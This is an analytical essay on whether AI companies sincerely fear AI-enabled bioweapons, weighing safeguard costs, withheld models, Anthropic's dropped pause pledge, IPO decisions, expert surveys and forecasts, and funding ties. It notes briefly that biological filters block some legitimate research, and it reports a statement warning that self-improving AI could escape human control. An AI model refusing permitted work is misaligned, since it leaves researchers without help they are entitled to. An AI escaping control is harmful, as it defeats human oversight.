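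The price of an act alone doesn't show whether a company is sincere, because the act might bring in more than it costs. It also matters how likely sincere and insincere companies would each be to do the same thing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a company believes its own warnings. If 60% of sincere companies would pay for expensive filters, but only 20% of insincere ones would, learning that the company paid for them raises the reader's estimate to 75%. If the company then keeps building stronger models, as 80% of sincere companies and 95% of insincere ones would, the estimate falls only to about 72%.

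People who think the continued race proves bad faith would reject the 80%. They assume that a frightened company would stop.

### Warnings from before there was a product

In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. In 2014 Elon Musk called AI humanity's biggest existential threat. In February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. Dario Amodei co-wrote a paper on AI accidents in 2016, while he worked at Google.

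None of them had a chatbot to sell, so they can't have invented the fear to advertise one. They weren't entirely disinterested, though, since DeepMind already had investors in 2011 and Altman was soon recruiting researchers and donors for a laboratory that promised safe AI. Meta's leaders have no similar record of early warnings. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's head, called doomsday talk about AI "pretty irresponsible" in 2017.

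Musk also backed his warnings with money, giving OpenAI tens of millions of dollars in the expectation that it would remain a nonprofit, according to ArcaMax, a news site. His later conduct is less consistent with those warnings. He incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in March 2023, the month he signed the letter asking for a six-month pause. The pause would have held back OpenAI but not a new company with no model to train. ArcaMax also reports that by February 2026 SpaceX and xAI were competing in a Pentagon contest to develop swarms of autonomous drones, although Musk had once argued against "new tools for killing people".

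### The price of biological safeguards

All five companies took some step against biological misuse in 2025, but the steps differed greatly.

| Company | What it did in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | In May, put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had passed its danger threshold |
| OpenAI | In July, treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology, also without definite evidence |
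| Google DeepMind | In August, reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for CBRN weapons |
| Meta | In February, promised not to release models that posed a high biological or chemical risk, and went on giving away models it judged safer |
| xAI | In July, released Grok 4 without a safety report. In August, published one that described filters for biological and chemical requests |

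Filters are a continuing expense. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that they accounted for close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. At that rate, a company that spent $20 billion a year running such models would pay close to $1 billion for filters. He also worried that competitors could save money by removing theirs.

The filters, which Anthropic tightened in 2026, also stop some legitimate work, possibly including the chikungunya application that Anthropic blocked. A virologist whose request Claude refuses can move their work and subscription to another company.

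The filters are some of the better evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI believe their biological warnings. An insincere company might still pay for filters, since the victims of an attack could sue it. But xAI released Grok 4 without even a safety report and stayed in business, which suggests that neither the law nor customers forced companies to be careful in the summer of 2025. The evidence for Google is similar but a little weaker, because earlier that year it released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the safety report.

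Anthropic's most expensive stand was its refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The dispute had nothing to do with biology. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within a day. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August 2026, ruling that the government had retaliated against it, but that a divided appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's supply-chain designation in September. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

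A company that cared only about money would probably have given way. The refusal is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept losses for some of their principles, but only indirect evidence about what they think of engineered viruses. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also warned in its prospectus that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", which had already happened by October 2026.

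### Two models held back

AI companies have twice announced that a model was too dangerous to release in full. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, a program that continued any text a user gave it, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published a much smaller version and said it was not sure withholding the largest one was the right decision. Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked at OpenAI at the time.

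In August two graduate students published their own copy of GPT-2, the model OpenAI had withheld. OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The feared flood of fake text did not follow. OpenAI was wrong about GPT-2 but right about where the technology was heading, since later and far better models did make spam and impersonation easier.

Holding back GPT-2 also cost OpenAI almost nothing, because it had no product sales to lose. The publicity may even have helped. A month after the announcement, OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion. People who consider the decision a publicity stunt can cite this timing, but OpenAI also expressed doubts about the decision publicly, which would be odd if it only wanted publicity.

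Anthropic gave up more with Claude Mythos Preview. *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, recounts that on April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for the model but did not intend to release it to the public. Instead, Anthropic gave access to selected technology companies so that they could fix their software before other developers had models as good at breaking into it. *Anthropic Warns Its New AI Could Enable ‘Weapons We Can’t Even Envision.’* (Small, 2026) puts the number of companies at about 40, including Amazon, Google, Apple and Nvidia.

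Small's headline attributes its most frightening words to the wrong speaker. Roman Yampolskiy, an outside researcher, said Mythos could enable biological, chemical and unimaginable new weapons. Anthropic said it held the model back because of cybersecurity. A reader who saw only the headline would think Anthropic had made a much wilder claim, and would later count it as a false alarm.

David Sacks was among the critics who responded by alleging regulatory capture, but even he conceded that Mythos's security findings looked real. The model had found thousands of serious flaws. Software companies can check reported flaws for themselves, unlike warnings about a virus that nobody has made.

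The restricted release may have been good business even if the flaws are real. Forty of the world's richest companies are valuable customers, and a developer short of computing power might prefer to sell an expensive model to a few such customers. But Anthropic did lose sales to everyone else, so its decision is better evidence of sincerity than OpenAI's was in 2019.

GPT-2 and Mythos are too few cases for a track record, and neither involved a weapon that kills people. GPT-2 is a poor reason to dismiss every new warning, since anyone who did so would have dismissed the warning about Mythos. Mythos is also a poor reason to trust the biological warnings, because it is evidence about software.

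### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risks. It defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready. PC Gamer quotes the original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

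On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped that promise. Semafor reports that one executive told *Time* it made no sense to bind the company alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down by itself without regulation. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said Anthropic was giving up the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

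Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause a month after Amodei wrote that models were probably nearing the biological abilities he feared. The timing looks bad, because such a promise requires no sacrifice while models are weak. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz asks to what extent the company broke promises. Employees and customers who chose Anthropic partly because of the pledge have some reason to feel misled.

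Anthropic's defenders reply that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and had said it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. That is a fair defence against the charge of lying, but it also means the promise was always a weaker signal than many people thought in 2023, because Anthropic could withdraw it whenever keeping it became a burden.

Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes recommendations for the whole industry, provides for regular risk reports and external review, and includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic revised it four more times by July 8. Outsiders can hardly hold a company to rules it rewrites every month or two, though the revisions may improve the policy.

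OpenAI loosened its rules earlier, saying in April 2025 that it might adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In 2023 it had promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI, but it dissolved the team responsible less than a year later. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

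A company can drop a pledge to pause unilaterally and still fear the technology. If it thinks the danger will arrive whoever builds the model, it gains little safety by stopping and loses its influence over the other companies. But a company that never believed in the danger would also drop the pledge, and would give the same reason. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge is therefore much better evidence of how it behaves under competition than of what its leaders believe.

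### Two decisions about selling shares

Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026 on safety grounds, telling *Fortune* on September 11 that it would be an "ill-advised moment". He said OpenAI needed to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest.

Delaying its public share sale would be a very expensive signal of OpenAI's concern about safety if that were the only reason, because the sale might have valued the company at $1 trillion. But Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, notes that the *New York Times* had reported in June that OpenAI was already leaning towards a delay. SpaceX's shares had risen after the company went public and then fallen quickly, and war in Iran was unsettling the markets. A company that expected a poor price would also have waited, and it would look better citing safety than market conditions.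 The delay is also a weaker signal than a cancellation, because postponing a sale costs far less than giving it up.

Anthropic, by contrast, sold shares to the public on November 19, ten weeks after Altman's interview. According to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), it raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest such sale ever. If Altman's delay is evidence of sincerity, Anthropic's sale is evidence against it, since both companies faced the same alarm that autumn.

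Anthropic did not need the money to survive. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates from the prospectus that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. But it had also committed to spending about $800 billion on computing power. Signing such contracts would be an enormous risk for a company that expects to slow down for long, because it will have to pay for the computers whether or not it has a new model to run on them.

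Mowshowitz also finds that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. The business plan in the prospectus centres on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. In September Amodei had cited AI's growing role in building its successors as a reason to slow down. Both statements could be sincere if he wants everyone to slow down but expects they won't.

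Selling shares will make later sacrifices harder in one respect, because public investors can complain and sue. But Mowshowitz reports that a special class of share will let Anthropic's founders largely run the company indefinitely. Because they will be freer than most executives to give up profit for safety, they will have less excuse for failing to do so.

### "Not a safe AI company"

The day before the sale, *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. It said that the company "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" and "is not a safe AI company", and that it had weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving rules. The Center for AI Safety organised it three and a half years after publishing the extinction statement that Altman, Amodei and Demis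 Hassabis of Google DeepMind had signed. The new statement had more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

People signed for very different reasons. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Guillaume Verdon founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, has long been sceptical of AI doom. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models, and Igor Babuschkin runs an AI company, so both have a commercial interest in the subject.

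The prospectus and the February policy support the charges about self-improving AI and weakened pledges. Neither charge implies that the danger is imaginary. The organisers attack Anthropic because they think the danger is real and the company is making it worse, so a sceptic who cites their statement as proof of fear-mongering has misunderstood them. The statement does not mention biological weapons.

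It is also a poor guide to how Anthropic compares with its competitors. The introduction says Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and singles out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company. It is reasonable to object to hypocrisy, but a company that makes no safety promises can't break any, and may be more dangerous.

In *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, warns against any company that persuades itself that everyone benefits if it dominates. That isn't an accusation that Anthropic's leaders are lying, since people who have persuaded themselves of something believe it.

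### Fearing AI and building it anyway

The companies' mixed conduct makes sense if their leaders fear the technology but also think the world is safer when they build it. In a document on how Claude should behave, Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet". It reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be at the front. A commenter on the forum Hacker News, kouteiheika, quotes the document and objects that the real risk is a technology that the rich and powerful keep to themselves.

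Amodei gave a similar answer in October 2026, when Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode asked why anyone should trust Anthropic after its draft bill leaked. Amodei said the company's strategy had always been a "race to the top", in which building frontier AI responsibly raises the standard for others, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026).

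There is some evidence that one company's safety policies can influence competitors and lawmakers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's, and GovAI notes that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But competitors can also influence a company to weaken its policies. When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, it gave its competitors' speed as the reason.

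A sincere company can also be wrong that entering the race reduces the danger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 15% if a careless company leads and 10% if a careful one does, and that a careful company has a one-in-three chance of taking the lead if it enters. Its entry then reduces the danger by about 1.7 percentage points. But if the added competition also makes every company hurry, and that raises the danger by two points whoever leads, its entry increases the danger by about 0.3 points overall. Nobody has measured either effect, and the people who must estimate them own shares in the company.

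Critics call this belief convenient because it lets its holders become rich and powerful by doing what they say they fear. The industry's history also counts against it. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI partly because they didn't want to leave advanced AI to Google. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic to put more weight on safety, and Musk later presented xAI as a safer alternative to OpenAI. Each time, founders who had a reason to distrust the existing companies added another competitor.

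A convenient belief may still be true, and Anthropic has sometimes acted on its version of the belief when doing so was inconvenient. It had a working Claude model in 2022 but held it back until after OpenAI released ChatGPT, letting a competitor become widely known. By March 2024, though, Anthropic was advertising Claude 3 as better than GPT-4.

The bet has another weakness for biological weapons, because an attacker needs only the least guarded model that is good enough. If a careful company's discoveries help careless ones catch up, its filters protect people for a while and then make little difference. Being ahead would still be useful if the company used the time to strengthen defences, as Anthropic tried to do for software with Mythos, but vaccines and cleaner air take much longer to supply than a software update.

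Outsiders could test the bet if companies said in advance what would make them stop, and the 2023 pledge was an attempt at that. In September 2026 Amodei instead offered independent evaluators permanent, employee-like access to Anthropic. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will grant this access even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. The evaluators might at least learn what happens when Anthropic's safety staff object to a release.

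## Whether people with no stake in AI companies agree

Many academics, forecasters and former officials share some of AI executives' fear of AI-enabled weapons, while others with similar qualifications think it is exaggerated. The executives' financial interests would more easily explain the warnings if only executives had this fear.

### What the 12% figure measures

The most quoted estimate from outside the companies comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. In three rounds between September and November 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. Between rounds they saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could change their own. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

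They gave a 12% chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took practical precautions, and 21% if they carried on as before. They also gave 12% for another category, dangerous AI capabilities. Adding the figures for the two categories would be a mistake, because an AI model that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong in both.

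In the survey, "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The weapons category included malware and autonomous weapons as well as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A cyberattack that cost banks $100 billion and killed nobody would therefore count. The survey can't show how much of the 12% comes from biological weapons.

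The experts also gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with precautions. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 70%. Saeri and colleagues warn that the risks are probably correlated and that they did not ask the experts to estimate this combined chance. Still, such high figures for every risk suggest that the panel tended to overestimate small probabilities. When the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, the most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, but only 27% included it.

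Participants in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Jobs at AI laboratories counted, so some participants may have had a stake in AI companies. The participants listed also include risk specialists from large corporations and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes. Some people nominated themselves, and everyone rated only the risks they knew about, which left as few as 34 raters for some risks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which has no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger of biological weapons, paid for the study.

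### Forecasts of an epidemic

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people.

The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The superforecasters gave similar estimates. Most participants thought AI wouldn't reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

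The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus, but at 0.4% if two measures were also in place. These were keeping the most capable models closed with safeguards that are hard to evade, and requiring DNA sellers to screen orders and customers. The experts therefore expected the two measures together to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

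This result counts against the view that limits on open-weight models only protect OpenAI and Anthropic, because outside experts thought keeping models closed was part of an effective defence. But the published summary gives only the combined effect of the two measures, so a critic can reasonably ask how much of the benefit would come from screening alone.

The institute later tested its forecasters against a real result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome of the trial in which 153 novices tried to produce a harmless virus.

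| | Predicted success, internet only | Predicted success, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The figures are medians. Every group overestimated how much AI would help, and the virologists' estimates were furthest from the result. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

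Before learning the trial's result, the median forecaster put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. That was no higher than the experts' original baseline, even though o3 had by then matched the virologists on the test. The two surveys involved different people and defined an outbreak slightly differently, but o3's test result seems to have raised forecasts less than the first group's hypothetical answers implied. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the trial's result, 26 lowered their forecasts, 30 did not change them and 9 raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%.

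The forecasters behind those medians disagreed widely. In the first round, a quarter of them put the chance at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. The forecasts covered accidental releases from laboratories as well as terrorism.

A yearly chance of 0.3% is about 1.5% over five years, and a yearly chance of 1.5% is about 7%. Both five-year figures are below 12%, even though they are for an outbreak with a lower death toll than the 272-expert survey's threshold for a catastrophe.

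### Assessments by governments and RAND

More than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio wrote the International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report noted that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons. It also stressed that the real-world effect remained uncertain. The report reviews existing research, so it depends partly on the companies' own tests. Bengio had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so he already had a position on the subject.

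The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs its own tests of AI models. In December 2025 it reported that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible plan for recovering a virus. It also found that models had become better than biologists with doctorates at giving advice on failed experiments. Both findings concern advice, not laboratory work. The institute doesn't sell models, but it relies on AI companies for early access to theirs.

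RAND has become more worried since its 2024 trial found no significant uplift. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND report from August that proposes nine measures, including controls on access to the most dangerous biological data. But the report's lead author, Steph Guerra, said that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed." Bill Gates said the following month that AI had crossed thresholds in biology early in the year. Both want stronger defences, but they disagree about how far the danger has progressed.

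In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) argues for building those defences before the danger becomes undeniable. She was responding to scientists' use of AI to produce new viruses. Bettelheim and Owens report that a Stanford team announced one such virus in August, made with a kind of AI other than a chatbot.

Outside scientists are sometimes more alarmed than the companies. Futurism reports that David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested a chatbot for an AI company, found its answers "chilling" and the company's later safety changes insufficient. OpenAI and Anthropic played down such tests. An Anthropic executive said there was an "enormous difference" between plausible text and what someone would need to act. Companies trying to spread as much fear as possible would have had good reason to agree with Relman.

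### Warning signs agreed in advance

Raj Panjabi, who led biosecurity work at the White House under President Biden, says that in 2023 the national security adviser asked him whether to activate the government's pandemic response by briefing the president. Bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia. Panjabi told the adviser to wait because the data did not show sustained spread between people, which his team had already agreed would be the sign of a pandemic.

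Panjabi wants governments to apply the same discipline to AI. He names three signs to watch for and a measure to go with each.

| Warning sign | Measure |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve experimental problems that once needed an expert's judgement | Independent testing of models before release |
| Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a DNA seller, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Tools to mark and trace what AI design programs produce |
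| AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening by DNA sellers, remotely operated laboratories and makers of desktop synthesis machines |

A chatbot that correctly answers a dangerous question would not trigger any of these. Panjabi focuses on whether AI can carry a design from the computer into the laboratory, and he writes that it has not yet removed the need for DNA, equipment and a place to work.

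His measures differ somewhat from the trigger in his story. Independent testing and tracing help detect the first two signs, so governments would need them in place beforehand. He doesn't say what should happen once a sign appears. "Substantially" would also need a number. For example, a government could agree to act if a trial showed that AI tripled novices' success in the laboratory.

Panjabi criticizes the White House Accord on Superintelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and the heads of several large AI companies signed on October 6, 2026. It asks companies to strengthen their controls on biological and other risks but largely lets them decide when a risk is serious. Three weeks earlier, Trump had called talk of AI's dangers a hoax.

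Panjabi also sits on the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former senior policymakers. According to the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), the commission wrote in July 2026 that AI "fundamentally transforms the biological threat landscape", which is stronger language than Guerra's. But the commission also wants to use AI for defence, and its *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) calls for investment in AI-enabled disease surveillance, diagnostics and treatments.

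### Biologists and historians who doubt the alarm

Mark Honigsbaum, a historian of epidemics, thinks biological weapons are a real danger, but one that people can exaggerate. In *Regulate or die!* (Honigsbaum, 2026), he says he can't judge the predictions of doom, but points out that a design for a virus is very different from a weapon, which would require an advanced laboratory and people willing to do dangerous experiments. He compares the alarm to earlier panics about people and computers. Earlier false alarms are a reason for caution about a new one, but they can't show what the latest models can do.

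Honigsbaum also cites three scientists who responded to Anthropic's report on misuse. Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, said many of the cases were basic research with "scary-sounding names", and objected to companies deciding which research may continue. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, called chatbots' current effect on biosecurity "modest". The virologist Angela Rasmussen said AI companies talk about imaginary bioweapons to avoid scrutiny of their products.

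Endy's judgement of how large the danger is now is compatible with Guerra's view that the worst thresholds lie ahead. Andersen's objection would apply even if the danger were large, because someone would still have to decide which scientists get access. Rasmussen accuses the companies of trying to evade regulation, but that is hard to reconcile with their requests for laws on biological risks.

The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina takes a middle position in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026). She accepts that AI helps people acquire knowledge faster but stresses that they still have to grow and handle pathogens. She also argues that viruses are usually very lethal or very contagious, seldom both, and that this trade-off is hard to overcome. Smallpox, which killed about three in ten of the people it infected, is an exception. A virus also doesn't have to be especially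 lethal to cause a catastrophe. COVID-19 killed millions even though most infected people survived.

Kaelber, a bioengineer who also studies how viruses jump between species, criticises both sides in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026). He thinks predictions of an AI-invented supervirus encourage extreme remedies, while dismissive biologists encourage complacency. He names the computational biologist Claus Wilke as one of those dismissive biologists. Wilke has relevant experience. Belshaw's *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon* notes that he has designed viruses on a computer and develops AI for designing proteins.

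Kaelber believes AI already lets moderately skilled people change existing viruses in dangerous ways, but can't invent a virus from nothing or replace the supplies needed to make one. His main evidence is the rising success rate of AI-designed proteins. In 2022 about one design in a thousand worked when scientists made it, and by 2025 about half did. A small team that once had to test a thousand designs to find a good one may now need to test only two.

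If he is right, the companies are warning of a real danger but proposing partly the wrong remedy. Slowing chatbot development or strengthening chatbots' safeguards would do little to stop the misuse of protein-design programs, which are mostly specialised tools. Kaelber's first priority is defence against known viruses, which would be useful even if AI never contributed to an attack.

### Computer scientists who doubt it

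Several analysts, including Sauvik Das, the Carnegie Mellon researcher who objects to media hype about existential risk, told ABC News they doubted AI would attack society as a whole. They said such warnings are usually vague. That is a fair criticism of many predictions about runaway AI, but it applies less to biological misuse, where researchers have measured performance on particular tasks and Panjabi has named signs that would change his mind.

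凤凰网's *多名研究人员称“AI末日论”存在夸大成分* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article, quotes sceptics who discuss viruses. Eric Xing, who heads an AI university in Abu Dhabi, said that anyone who equates a virus's blueprint with the virus itself is either lying for attention or ignorant. Anselm Levskaya, a Google engineer who has built DNA synthesisers, said that scientists would still have to assemble the virus and test whether it could spread and evade the immune system, which nobody can determine with a computer alone.

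Levskaya's point is correct and matches what laboratory trials have found. But Xing's accusation applies to few of the people who have studied the subject. Guerra, Panjabi and Kaelber all say that a design is not a weapon, and they worry because AI may make the remaining steps easier. Jürgen Schmidhuber, another AI researcher in the article, said that many people confuse AI pursuing its own goals with humans using AI as a tool. The biological warnings are mostly about humans using AI.

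### Who pays the experts

Much of the research on biological risks from AI depends on one donor. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, mainly distributes the money of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has given tens of millions of dollars each to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and to CSET at Georgetown, and gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023 alone. It has also funded the Forecasting Research Institute, GovAI, SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. In 2022 it gave MIT about $13 million for research led by Neil Thompson, an author of the survey behind the 12% figure, but it did not fund that survey.

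The donor, Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic, although he has reportedly moved much of his stake into a nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. These links don't make the research false, but they mean that some of these organisations are less clearly free of a stake in AI companies than they first seem.

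The experts also know and advise one another. GovAI thanks the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, and Karnofsky in the acknowledgements of its bioterrorism risk model. Esvelt has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. Krystal Jackson and Peter Slattery, two of the more worried analysts ABC News interviewed, co-authored the 272-expert survey. Treating the interviews and the survey as separate evidence would therefore count some of the same people twice.

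Research funded by a donor worried about these risks doesn't always produce alarming results. RAND published its finding of no significant uplift in January 2024, soon after receiving Open Philanthropy's grants. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that its forecasters had overestimated AI and then lowered their estimates of the risk. Open Philanthropy made biosecurity a priority in 2015, years before chatbots could answer questions about viruses, so its interest in pandemics can't have begun as a way to advertise chatbots.

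In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI policy fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a programme run by another nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told Politico that the fellows could steer Congress towards focusing on distant catastrophes and adopting licensing rules that would help leading companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

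Horizon replied that it did not exist to promote particular policies. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows. Both replies could be true and still not fully answer the critics, because a programme can attract people who already share its donor's concerns without instructing them. But congressional offices also choose which fellows to accept, and senators can ignore a fellow's advice. Critics would have a stronger case if they could name provisions that legislators adopted because of the fellows.

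Two months later Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were supporting another group of AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Legislators with few technical staff were accepting help paid for by people on several sides of the debate.

### How worry and doubt select people

Experts who study a danger may have chosen the subject because it worried them. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 biologists think AI makes biological weapons much more dangerous. If 30% of those 200 and 5% of the other 800 go on to study the danger, the field will have 60 worried members and 40 who are not. A survey of the field would then find that 60% hold a view shared by only 20% of all biologists. These numbers are invented, but grants for work on catastrophic risk could easily have such an effect.

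The same selection can also produce doubters. An engineer who thought AI would soon help terrorists might leave a company that builds it, and those who stayed would be less worried on average. Levskaya works for Google. Aidan Gomez, who told Business Insider that the debate had slid into science fiction, runs the AI company Cohere. Xing co-founded a company that develops AI for biology. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, the review that found no immediate danger in 2024, also had co-authors at Cohere and Mistral, which sell AI models, as well as academics who didn't work for such companies.

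Virologists have a professional interest as well. In July 2026 the Trump administration issued a policy to stop research it considered too dangerous, and fear of engineered viruses could lead to more restrictions on their work. Andersen may be right that ordinary research is being given frightening names, but overreaction would hurt his profession. Panjabi has the opposite interest, because after leaving the White House he joined Flagship Pioneering, the investment firm that founded the vaccine maker Moderna.

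Superforecasters are harder to accuse of either bias, because the institute invites them for their accuracy on other subjects, not their views on AI. They came closest to predicting the results of the laboratory trial. Parry and colleagues also identified the 15 respondents who predicted the trial most accurately, ten of them superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. After learning the results, this group gave a median estimate of a one-in-1,000 chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage, though predicting one trial well doesn't guarantee good judgment about rare disasters.
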